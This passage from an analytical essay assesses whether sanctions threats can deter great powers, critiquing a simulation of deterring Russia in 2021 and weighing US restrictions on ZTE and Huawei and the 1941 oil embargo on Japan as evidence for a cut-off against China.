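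The threat succeeds in the simulation partly because it only has to increase the two countries' combined losses from war by about 3%, or less than $1 billion in 1995 prices. The chance of peace depends on the square of those losses, so this increase is enough to raise it from 94% to 100%. That gap is small because Mayer and colleagues assume that peace was certain in 1995. If the chance of peace had been 90% that year, it would have been about 85% in 2021, and the 2024 sanctions would have restored it only to about 90%.

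The model's sanctions are based on trade after 2022 and cut sales of the restricted goods by about 64%. That figure seems to come from an equation in logarithms, in which case the real fall would be closer to 47% and the simulated threat is somewhat too strong. The model also uses the losses of the actual war, although Russia's leaders almost certainly expected a shorter war with smaller losses. A government that expects to win in days has less reason to worry about sanctions that take years to work.

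The largest assumption is that Russia would have believed the threat. Mayer and colleagues calculate the sanctions' cost to Russia but not to the governments imposing them. President Joe Biden warned Vladimir Putin of severe economic measures in December 2021, and Russia invaded 11 weeks later. Putin may have doubted that European countries would give up Russian gas, or he may have believed the warning and accepted the cost. Western governments took two years of war to agree on the 2024 sanctions, so a promise to impose them all immediately would have been hard to believe in 2021.

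### From seven partial cases to a total cut-off

By a strict standard, only one of the six American measures succeeded, the ban on ZTE. Counting the two software cases of 2025 as well, which takes a looser standard, gives three successes. If the six were a random sample of similar threats, one success would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%, and three successes with a rate from 12% to 88%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the two software cases belong to the same dispute and so are not independent.

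The cases are more useful as evidence of what governments are willing to do. Washington has kept restrictions on Huawei for more than seven years at considerable cost to American companies, so a rival would be unwise to assume that it always gives way. But it reversed the ZTE ban in three months and the software stop in about five weeks, both during trade negotiations. Beijing therefore has more reason to believe an American threat when China has nothing to offer in exchange, or when Washington would refuse the offer.

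None of these cases shows how China would respond to a total cut-off. ZTE's Chinese customers could turn to Huawei, and Huawei could still buy older chips and many licensed goods. The demands were also modest compared with those a total cut-off might be used to enforce. ZTE agreed to pay $1.4 billion to survive, but that is little evidence of whether the Chinese government would give up its claim to Taiwan or slow its AI development.

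The United States last cut off a great power from a vital supply in July 1941, when it froze Japan's assets and, in effect, stopped oil sales to the country. Japan bought about 80% of its oil from American companies. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw its troops from China and French Indochina. The threat was believable because the cut-off had already begun, and the United States suffered little from the lost sales. Japan's leaders refused to withdraw or to wait while their reserves, enough for perhaps two years, ran down. They attacked in December to seize other sources of oil.

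The comparison with Japan is a loose one. China today has nuclear weapons, a far larger economy and a large stock of chips that would keep working, and the United States depends on Chinese goods much more than it ever depended on Japanese ones. But the hypothetical examples assumed that the rival could only concede or accept the loss, and Japan went to war instead.
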